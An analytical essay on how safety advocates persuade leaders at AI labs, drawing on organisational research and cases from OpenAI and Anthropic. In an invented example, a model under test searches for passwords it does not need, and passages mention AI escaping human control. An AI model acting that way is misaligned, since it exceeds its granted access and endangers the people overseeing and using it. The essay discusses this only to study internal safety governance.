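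These accounts are a good source for how managers think about persuasion, but a poorer one for what persuades leaders. A manager who won an argument by luck may remember it as skill, and managers who gave up or left after a bad experience are less likely to be around to tell their stories. Rules about timing, for example, would be hard to draw from such accounts. Early in a model's development, a delay would disrupt little, but there is little evidence to justify it. Shortly before the launch, a researcher has much better evidence, but a delay would be much more disruptive.

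Other studies surveyed the managers whom employees were trying to persuade, or put people in the managers' position. *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, a summary from the University of Michigan's Ross business school, describes research by David Mayer, Ashford and two colleagues on how employees argue for social causes such as protecting the environment. In a survey of 141 working adults, almost half had raised such an issue with management. They reported the most success when they used moral language and tied the issue to the organisation's mission. In a second survey, of 88 pairs of employees and managers, the employees described their arguments, and the managers rated how persuasive these were and reported whether the organisation had responded. Moral language that fitted the mission was again associated with more time, money and attention for the issue, while moral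 or economic language alone was less effective.

An experiment by the same team suggested the opposite. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine being supervisors at a manufacturing company where an employee had proposed a green technology. The participants found the economic case more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer thought they might have answered based on how they believed managers should decide. The experiment could control for differences between employees that the surveys could not, but only the surveys involved real managers, so neither clearly outweighs the other.

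Moral arguments may fit more easily at AI labs than at a manufacturer, because several labs have missions that mention safety or benefit to humanity. But a chief executive may believe that the world is safer when her careful company stays ahead of careless ones. She will then see an on-time release as part of the mission, and a researcher who appeals to the mission will have to argue about that belief too.

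Managers also respond more favourably to employees with more expertise, credibility and status, according to research cited by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). Three laboratory experiments varied the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, the message (such as whether it included a solution) and the setting (such as whether the workplace encouraged speaking up). At least one factor of each type changed how people rated the speaker's performance. Most of the effects were indirect, with people giving better ratings when they liked the speaker or thought the speaker meant well and was being constructive. Colleagues who suspect a safety researcher of wanting to shut the company down would presumably doubt that the researcher means well, however good the evidence.

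A person's standing only partly explains whether leaders act on a warning. *Antecedents of voice endorsement* (2023) reviewed 53 articles on why managers take up what employees tell them and sorted the influences into five groups, including the speaker and the idea. A strong result from an unknown engineer can persuade leaders, particularly if others can check it.

Much of this research also deals with suggestions, whereas safety champions often give warnings. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (2017) distinguishes promotive voice, which proposes an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which points out something harmful. A request to delay a release usually contains both, since the researcher warns of a danger and proposes a test. Healy's gas-cleaning system and the green technology in the experiment were closer to suggestions, so, like Schon's research on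 new inventions, they are an imperfect guide to requests for delay.

### How champions differ from their colleagues

In *Champions of Technological Innovation* (1990), Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins used questionnaires and interviews to compare 25 champions with 25 matched colleagues who were not champions. The champions were more innovative and more willing to take risks. They tried to influence others more often and used a wider variety of tactics. They also showed more transformational leadership, which means inspiring people with a vision instead of bargaining with them.

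More attempts could explain part of a champion's success without any special talent for persuasion. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, somebody who tries once succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Somebody who tries five times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Leaders remember earlier attempts to raise a risk, and these affect how they respond to later ones. *To speak up effectively or often?* argues that speaking up often improves the reputation of people who make good points and harms that of people who make weak ones. If so, persistence would widen the gap in reputation between a champion whom leaders trust and a colleague they already consider a nuisance.

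Howell and Higgins's comparison seems to conflict with *Out on a Limb*, where individual differences did not matter. But Ashford and colleagues studied how willing managers in general were to raise one particular issue, while Howell and Higgins studied people who had already become champions of a technology. Favourable conditions might get many employees to speak once, while only a few unusual ones persist after a refusal. A comparison of 25 pairs can't establish this, or show whether boldness leads people to become champions or success as a champion makes them bolder.

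Later work turned the description into a questionnaire. NCCMT's *Identifying champions to promote innovation*, a guide from a Canadian public health centre, presents a 14-item scale that Howell and Higgins developed with Christine Shea. It covers enthusiasm and confidence about an innovation, persistence in adversity, and getting the right people involved. Persistence and a good choice of allies would help a safety champion too. Confidence suits the role less well, because a researcher must express doubt to be honest about a borderline result, and one who hides that doubt will lose credibility if the danger turns out to be small.

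### How people earn and spend standing

The psychologist Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed a theory of how people become able to disagree with a group. Members gain "idiosyncrasy credit", which he defined as how far they may deviate from the group's expectations before it punishes them. The credit consists of other members' favourable impressions. People earn it through competence at the group's main task and personal qualities such as friendliness or status outside the group. They lose it when they perform badly or break with expectations, and if they lose all of it, the group no longer sees them as a member.

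Under this theory, newcomers gain status by going along with the group, especially if they are also visibly good at the work, and the credit they accumulate later allows them to dissent. Hollander used this to explain why leaders seem both to conform to a group's norms and to change them. For a safety researcher, the theory implies a slightly uncomfortable strategy of building useful things, helping to meet deadlines, and objecting only once colleagues have reason to listen. Somebody who joins a lab because of worries about its models may have to go along with a few releases before objecting, and could become used to doing so.

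Raising the same objection also hurts some people's standing more than others'. In a footnote, Hollander proposed that a high-status person loses less credit than a marginal member for the same deviation. Suppose a respected scientist and a recent recruit both call for a delay that later proves unnecessary. Colleagues may decide that the scientist was being careful and that the recruit panicked. The recruit then has less credit for the next warning, which makes it harder to build a reputation.

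A formal safety role changes what colleagues expect of the person who holds it. Hollander argued that leaders have more freedom than others to break the group's general norms, but can easily lose credit by going against what people expect of their role. If the group wants a leader to innovate, the leader can even lose status by taking a passive course that seems safe. By the same reasoning, a head of safety loses less credit by objecting than an engineer does, because objecting is part of the job, and could lose credit by approving everything. However, a chief executive learns less from an objection they expected. If the head of safety asks for more time before every release, the chief executive can't tell from the requests which releases are dangerous.

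People can also have different amounts of credit with different groups. An AI safety researcher might have plenty with other researchers and very little with the executives who set the launch date. Hollander added that group members probably need to believe that a leader strongly and sincerely wants to belong. This may be one reason threats to resign are hard to use repeatedly, since each one gives colleagues grounds to doubt that the person wants to belong.

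Hollander noted that having a lot of credit need not lead to influence. A lab's leaders may tolerate an eminent scientist's warnings for years, and even be proud of them, without changing a single release. Standing requires leaders to believe the person as well as tolerate them. Hollander's paper presented no new data, and he accepted that treating credit as a single balance, which everyone agrees on and the person knows and can draw on, is only an approximation.

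Still, the theory helps to explain why warnings about rare disasters are so hard to sustain. Suppose a delay costs a lab £1 million, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it prevents £100 million of harm. The delay is worthwhile, because it saves

0.02 × £100 million = £2 million

on average. But 49 out of 50 such warnings will come to nothing. If a researcher gives ten of them, each about an unrelated danger, the probability that none proves right is

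0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

More than four in five researchers who did this would have no success to show after ten justified warnings, and colleagues who judged them by results would reasonably conclude that they were alarmists. They would keep their standing only if leaders judged the reasoning behind each warning, or if they had earned enough credit from other work to make up for the lack of visible successes. Even a successful warning may not help much, because if the lab fixes a fault before it causes harm, sceptics can doubt that the harm would have occurred.

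### A request for ten more days

The following invented case puts these pieces together. Jonas tests models for hacking ability at an AI lab and has no safety post. The lab plans to release a model in eight days. In 3 of 200 test runs, the model searched for passwords that it did not need for its task. Jonas wants the lab to delay the release by ten days so that his team can run the test 2,000 more times. The chief executive estimates that the delay would cost £4 million, and that a serious fault would cost £50 million if it reached customers. For simplicity, assume that the extra runs would reveal any such fault and that engineers could then fix it. If p is the probability she gives to a serious fault, she should wait when

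p × £50 million > £4 million

which means when p is above 8 per cent.

Suppose first that Jonas has standing. He has worked at the lab for five years, and further tests confirmed four of his five earlier warnings. He sees little risk to his image, so he writes to the chief executive the same afternoon. He presents the result as a gap in the evidence, avoids blaming the team that approved the launch date, and attaches a plan that lists the results that would clear the model. He has already spoken to the head of security, who supports him. The chief executive hasn't read the test logs, but given Jonas's record she puts the probability of a serious fault at 30 per cent. Waiting is then worth £15 million to her and costs £4 million, so she postpones the release.

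Suppose instead that Jonas joined six weeks ago. He has the same logs and can write the same plan. He hesitates for two days because he doesn't know whether such results are normal at this lab and worries that colleagues might think the question naive. He then sends the plan to his manager, who forwards it without comment. The chief executive has seen many odd results from new staff turn out not to matter, and puts the probability at 5 per cent. Waiting is worth only £2.5 million to her, so she releases the model on time.

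A person's record is evidence about how seriously to take their warning, so the chief executive isn't being foolish in either version. But the model is equally dangerous in both, and the lab acts on the danger only if Jonas has worked there long enough.

An ally could change the outcome in the second version. If an experienced colleague repeats some of the runs, gets the same result and signs the request, the chief executive might raise her estimate to 10 per cent. Waiting would then be worth £5 million, just enough to justify the delay. Jonas would in effect be relying on the colleague's standing. The colleague would be taking a risk for someone they had known for six weeks, and might prefer to wait for a clearer case.

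If the lab waits and the 2,000 runs find nothing, the established Jonas still has four confirmed warnings out of six, but the new Jonas has none out of one and will probably want firmer evidence before he speaks again. If the runs confirm the fault, the new Jonas has begun to build a record. If the lab releases the model on time and no customer complains in the first month, the chief executive will probably count that against him, even though a fault that appears in 3 runs out of 200 could take much longer to cause trouble.

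## How much have safety advocates changed inside AI companies?

Most of what researchers know about real people in Jonas's position comes from interviews with "responsible AI" staff at technology companies. These employees try to find and reduce harms, such as racial bias, in their companies' products. They seldom deal with biological weapons or with models that escape human control. But like safety researchers at an AI lab, they often have to ask a product team to spend money or miss a launch date for the sake of people outside the company.

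### What responsible-AI staff say about their work

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. The volunteers met half of the definition of a champion, because their jobs did not require the work, but people did not always listen to them.

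Participants most often said that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from bad press. Some therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One person sent screenshots of a system's problematic results to influential colleagues. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, and the company set up a full-time team only because of their results. A few champions persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, which sometimes made it easier to get money and staff.

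These cases are good evidence that informal influence can create formal posts. They don't show how often this happens, because Rakova and colleagues found participants partly through other participants, and people who had tried and given up were probably harder to find. Some interviewees had left their organisations within about a year.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current and former AI ethics staff at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Their colleagues were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff had no authority to require changes before a launch, and senior managers had little reason to side with them against a product team. Academics had repeatedly criticised one company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there who worked outside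 AI ethics said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced.

Ethics staff therefore had to win support one person at a time. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, asked around to find out who had the most influence in a product team, and made sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha said she had to ask engineers for help without asking too often. Whether a company dealt with a problem could depend on whether two employees got along. Some ethics staff stopped working with teams that were indifferent or annoyed, though those teams may well have needed them most.

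Kate, another interviewee, hardly ever used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, which she found everyone could support. This is a sensible way to win support for an issue, but it hides the advocate's influence. If engineers correct a bias and record the change as a quality improvement, later readers of the record won't credit the ethics team.

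Staff who openly argued for caution faced a high standard of proof. James was an intern at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and during his time there he saw no evidence strong enough to show this. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation could break up relationships that ethics staff had spent months building, even when nobody left the company.

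The personal risk was considerable. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Many participants told Ali and colleagues that people from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face such pressure. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused an interview, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The study may therefore be missing the worst stories, as well as those of people who were too content or too busy to reply.

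More recent research suggests that persuading leaders isn't enough. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studied a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI procedures. The researchers had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on three meetings of the governance team and eight of project teams, and following a data scientist through four working sessions, they concluded that the bigger problem was that the intended users felt little connection to these tools or resisted them. The study covers a single organisation, but *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from six years and found that practitioners still had limited training and uneven support from their organisations.

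None of this interview research counts how many decisions advocates changed, or compares a product that had an advocate with a similar one that didn't. The public record is even less reliable. Suppose an advocate raises 20 concerns and the company acts on 12 of them, a success rate of 60 per cent. If the company announces one of the 12 safeguards, and 3 of the 8 failures become public when a product causes trouble, outsiders see one success in four cases, or 25 per cent. If the company instead announces six safeguards and keeps all the failures confidential, outsiders see a rate of 100 per cent. Both distortions are likely at AI labs, because the labs publicise their precautions and critics publicise the labs' failures.

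AI labs also differ from the companies in these studies. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees in late 2023, and some of its most eminent scientists were among those most worried about AI. If status alone were enough to change a company, those scientists should have been able to change OpenAI.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, which is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the four years.

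This was an unusually specific promise, and OpenAI would hardly have made it to a team without Sutskever's and Leike's standing, but it was smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and planned to use 25 a year. The team's share would be 20 units, or 5 a year. If the company then bought more computers and doubled its total use every year, the team's 5 units would fall from 20 per cent of the total in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

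The team apparently didn't get even this much. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its allocation had never come close to the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute their account. But when Leike resigned that month, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and had found it harder and harder to get its research done.

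Computing power was only part of Leike's complaint. He accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), and said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time before they reached a "breaking point". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and the effects on society. Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had been laying the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely, and pointed to the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4.

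The leadership's side of the argument deserves some weight. Every research team at an AI lab wants more chips, and someone has to refuse most of the requests. A team studying systems that don't exist yet also can't easily show that an extra thousand chips would have made anyone safer. James had the same difficulty at his internship. However, OpenAI's leaders presumably knew all this when they promised the 20 per cent.

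In December 2023, the team published a study in which a small model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine smarter than themselves. On language tasks, the resulting model performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, which was much better than its supervisor but below what GPT-4 was capable of. OpenAI also set up a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. These efforts expanded knowledge about safety, but there is no public evidence that they made OpenAI change or delay a product.

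The company had promised Sutskever and Leike chips, but neither man's position gave him the right to demand them. Other people decided each month how to divide the chips, and nobody outside the leadership could check how many the two men had received. If they had won an argument for more chips in the autumn of 2023, outsiders would not have known. The dispute became public because Leike resigned and other people talked to a journalist.

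### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Sutskever also had much more formal power than the responsible-AI staff because he was one of six board members of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and the board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, he and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts.

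Some of the people involved testified under oath in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board, and that he believed it showed a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to CTech. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, said he had told different people opposite things and at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

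Testimony under oath is better evidence than the anonymous reports that circulated in 2023, but these witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati had founded rival AI companies, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI. OpenAI argued that Musk, who owns another competitor, was mainly trying to damage it. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and cited Musk's early push for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla.

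The participants also disagree about whether the dismissal had much to do with safety. OpenAI said in March 2024 that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said later that year that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever's testimony falls between these accounts. He said that Altman had undermined executives and pitted them against one another, which was "not conducive to any grand goal". According to CTech, such goals included the safe development of artificial general intelligence.

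These accounts can be reconciled, because directors who don't believe what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular product has alarmed them.

The board had the right to dismiss Altman, and nobody disputed this at the time. It gave way because the employees could leave. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI at 100 under a new chief executive if everyone stayed, and at 60 under Altman, and that its value fell in proportion to the number of people who left. With 700 of 770 employees, or 91 per cent, threatening to go, and a probability q that they would all do it, the directors should have held firm only if

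100 × (1 − 0.91q) > 60

which means only if q was below about 44 per cent. Directors who thought a smaller OpenAI would be safer might have valued it differently. But the employees were threatening to continue the same work at Microsoft, where this board would have had no say over it at all.

The employees probably had motives besides loyalty to Altman. They had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. The board also gave them little reason to change their minds, because it published its conclusion about Altman's candour without the evidence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about what the lack of candour had been, and described the dismissal as "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Evidence can persuade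 people regardless of who presents it, but only if they can see it. Sutskever had spent a year preparing to convince a few directors, but the outcome depended on hundreds of colleagues and an investor.

Sutskever was probably the most admired scientist at OpenAI, but most of its staff still sided with Altman, and the decision to dismiss him was reversed. Colleagues who trust someone's scientific judgment may not trust their judgment about who should run the company. In court, Sutskever defended his part in the dismissal but said he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed, which is also a plausible reason why he signed the letter.

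Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had been willing to use the board's strongest power, left the board when Altman returned. Six months later, the new board set up the Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and he helped oversee the safety of his own company's work until he left the committee that September.

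The crisis may also have made Altman or later boards more careful in ways that nobody has reported. Directors can achieve a lot with a private warning, and if it works, nobody has a reason to mention it. The public knows about November 2023 because the directors went as far as dismissing Altman.

### Jared Kaplan's two positions at Anthropic

Jared Kaplan has had both a founder's standing and a formal say over releases at Anthropic. Kaplan, a physicist, co-founded the company and is its chief science officer. At OpenAI, he co-wrote a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. In October 2024 he also became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, taking over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

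Kaplan probably still holds the post. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor, and NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan*, a June 2026 profile on a minor website, lists him as the officer. The company's current policy describes the officer's duties but doesn't name anyone.

A founder is harder to ignore than an ordinary employee in the same job. Kaplan has known Dario Amodei, the chief executive, for years, and understands the technical evidence well enough to question the people who present it. He presumably also has power as an owner. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's IPO prospectus, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Kaplan resigned as officer, he would lose the right to approve releases but keep most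 of his other influence.

The same facts are also the main objection to the arrangement. Kaplan's scientific work has helped make models more capable, and as officer he judges whether those models are safe. He also gains when the company does well. The EU's Code of Practice tries to prevent this combination for the executive who monitors risks, although Anthropic may have given that task to someone else. A founder may be more willing than an employee to tell the chief executive he is wrong, but may also find it harder to believe that the company they started together is doing something dangerous.

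Kaplan took the post just as its holder's judgement became more important. The version of the policy Anthropic published the same day expanded the officer's duties and no longer required tests specified in advance. Instead, staff had to make a case that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Critics objected that the decision now depended on what Amodei and Kaplan personally thought.

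In at least one case, the company used this discretion cautiously. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. A rule requiring proof of danger would have allowed weaker safeguards. Kaplan was the officer at the time, so he shared responsibility for the decision, but Anthropic has not published who argued for it or whether anyone opposed it.

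In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer propose such changes, so if Kaplan was still the officer, he was one of two people formally responsible for proposing this one. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan's influence may have made the company more cautious in 2025 and less bound by its own rules in 2026. Both are consistent with sincere concern about safety, because people who share that concern disagree about whether it helps for one company to stop.

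The events of November 2026 depended on a similar judgement. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company can reach it by observing or expecting progress at twice the normal rate, if AI could plausibly account for much of the increase. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which makes

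3 × 3 = 9

and doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which makes

9 × 9 = 81

Judging whether this has happened requires estimating how much progress there would have been without AI's help. Anthropic reworded the threshold in July 2026 and admitted that it had been difficult to define.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the research threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 30 November, the company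 announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

The pause is a much bigger step than anything the Superalignment team is known to have obtained. It is also surprising, because a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the original prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. But the pause is poor evidence of Kaplan's influence. Amodei announced it, and other employees, METR and the lawyers working on the prospectus may all have had a part in it. Kaplan may have pushed for it, agreed to it or argued for something stricter.

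Amodei's views make the question even harder to answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he began working on the risks of AI in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and that the size of the risks depends on what developers choose to do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this is a case where the adviser and the leader want nearly the same thing. Such an adviser's proposals almost always succeed, but the leader might have made the same decisions alone after studying the case. The adviser's influence is easiest to detect when the two disagree, and neither Anthropic nor Kaplan has described a release that Kaplan and Amodei disagreed about.

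Outside critics think the company's caution is much too limited. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement by scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders. They accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. A pause on general releases doesn't fully address their objection, since a company can keep training new models and using them for its own research without selling them. If the critics are right, even an officer who could block every release would not control the more important decision, which is whether to build self-improving AI.

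### Paul Christiano's seat at OpenAI

OpenAI gave Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, a formal role in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. He had earned his standing long before, when he led OpenAI's alignment research and contributed to the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The method became central to making chatbots useful, so Christiano had helped with the company's main task as well as warning about its dangers. Hollander thought people earned the right to dissent through this kind of contribution. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on testing advanced models.

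News reports made Paul Christiano's appointment sound slightly stronger than it was. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. He can presumably listen and speak there, but he has to persuade the members who vote. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) said the safety committee has final authority over releases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves ordinary releases to the chief executive or a delegate, so this is true only in the sense that the board can reverse their decisions.

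Even so, Christiano's position differs from Leike's. Leike worked for the people he was criticising, and they controlled his team's access to chips. Christiano belongs to a body that supervises those people and can demand reports from them. He also has formal access to the committee's discussions, whereas an outside critic with the same expertise would have to rely on what OpenAI published. But he left the company in 2021, and many of the colleagues who trusted him then have probably left too. He may know less than a current employee about which worrying results never reach the board.

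OpenAI seems to have known that it was appointing a critic. According to Jordan News, Christiano has warned that AI could soon create a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice and said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. A sceptic could reply that his reputation helps the company whether or not anyone follows his advice. The announcement mentions OpenAI's commitments in connection with reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are likely to welcome a director like him.

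The appointment also limits Christiano's work in government. He remained a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models, but he must recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is a sensible precaution against a conflict of interest, but the government loses one of its most experienced advisers on the work he was best known for there. The public gains overall only if he achieves more on the committee than he would have as a tester.

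It is too early to judge whether he will. He has one vote among several, so his influence will depend on whether he can persuade Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, and the other members, and on whether staff bring him problems in time. A resignation or a public quarrel would show that he had failed to persuade them on some issue. If he succeeds, perhaps by getting the committee to ask for another month of tests before OpenAI has announced a release date, the public will see only the model's release on the date the company announces.

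## What does an organisation lose when a champion leaves?

Even close colleagues can struggle to tell how much depends on a safety champion. This becomes easier to see when the champion leaves and everyone else has to manage without them. If a practice then stops, people may disagree about what the organisation has lost.

### Five possible losses

Suppose Jonas, the engineer who asked for ten more days of tests, resigns after five years at his lab. The lab could lose his unwritten knowledge, his working relationships, his credibility with leaders, his drive to keep raising the issue, and the example he set for colleagues who were unsure whether to speak.

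Unwritten knowledge is whatever Jonas knew about the work but never wrote down. He may remember that one test gives false alarms after every software update, and that a result much like the latest one proved serious two years ago. His successor inherits the test logs, but can't tell from them which odd result deserves a week of work. Colleagues may not notice that this knowledge is gone, since no record shows that he had it.

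Engineers on other teams told Jonas about strange results before they wrote them up, and he knew whom to ask for spare computing time. When he leaves, his colleagues also lose the benefit of these relationships. If the people who test models and the people who train them dealt with each other mainly through Jonas, they lose their main link even though both groups still work there.

The champion's credibility with leaders affected how they read the evidence. In the earlier example, his record made the chief executive act on a test result that she would have discounted from a newcomer. If he leaves on good terms, he can soften the loss by vouching for his successor, but people usually have to earn much of their credibility themselves. In Martin, Bergeron and Gaboury's *Champions as catalysts for change* (2025), a study of Canadian clinics, a respiratory therapist said she had to prove herself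 to her colleagues before they would trust her about a change in how they worked.

The drive to keep raising an issue matters because people can agree with a warning and then forget it. A doctor in the same study said people had so many priorities that they just didn't remember, and that it helped to have somebody bring the subject up all the time. Schlueter, Arena and colleagues (2025), in *Promising approaches to support sustained colorectal cancer screening promotion strategies*, interviewed 27 people whose organisations help American clinics screen more patients for bowel cancer. They described champions who kept screening in view among competing priorities and made sure new staff learned the procedures. One interviewee's organisation had stopped working with some clinics, which later reported that their screening rates had dropped without anyone to hold them to account. Hardly anybody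 in a clinic is against finding cancer early, so these clinics had probably turned their attention to other work.

Some champions work to make themselves less necessary. *Understanding the sustainability of implementing HIV services in criminal justice settings* describes a team leader who, interviewees recalled, kept insisting that a new practice become the corrections department's own policy rather than one contractor's habit. If she succeeded, the practice could continue without her defending it every month. At an AI lab, part of this work starts again with every model, because each one produces new results for people to argue about.

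Finally, colleagues learn from what happens to a champion. *Understanding the Role of Clinical Champions*, a theoretical paper, proposes that champions change other clinicians' behaviour partly by demonstrating the new behaviour themselves and building support among their peers. The employees Randel and colleagues studied were more willing to raise issues if they knew somebody who had done so successfully. How a champion leaves therefore matters. If Jonas leaves for a better job and the chief executive thanks him for his warnings, colleagues may continue to follow his example. If he leaves after losing an argument about a release, they may conclude that speaking up is likely to end their careers.

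Small losses can combine into a large one. Imagine that a lab acts on a danger only if somebody interprets the test result correctly, learns from other teams that the problem is widespread, raises it, and convinces the leaders. If Jonas manages each step 90 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, the lab acts on

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about two in three of the dangers. If his successor manages each step 70 per cent of the time, the lab acts on

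0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

or about one in four. The successor is only moderately worse at everything, but the lab now acts on little more than a third as many dangers as before. Anyone who investigated the decline would find no single failure large enough to explain it.

### Programmes that lost their champions

Most of the direct evidence on champions leaving comes from health care, and much of it is weak. *Champions to enhance implementation of clinical and community-based interventions in cancer* (Nicola, Nataliansyah and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 studies and listed high turnover of champions among the major barriers to using them well. But it found that many of the studies lacked evidence on how the champions themselves had affected the results, and only eight were randomised controlled trials.

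Sopcak, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation of the BETTER 2 program*, studied a Canadian programme at three practices in Newfoundland and Labrador. A nurse or similar clinician spent about an hour with each patient, planning screening tests and changes in diet or exercise. When a doctor who had championed the programme left one of the practices, recruitment and uptake noticeably stalled there. A single case like this is hard to interpret.

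When the doctor left, the programme lost its advocate, but the nurse practitioner who ran it there also lost the collaborating doctor she needed in order to practise. Her work would have run into trouble even if the departing doctor had disliked the programme. A manager also told Sopcak and colleagues that patients in such a small, close-knit community took a while to gain confidence in anyone new, and a newcomer was trying to win them over at the time. Work at a lab could also stop if its head of safety resigned and nobody else had the authority to approve a test plan. It would not resume until the lab filled the post, however little influence the previous holder had.

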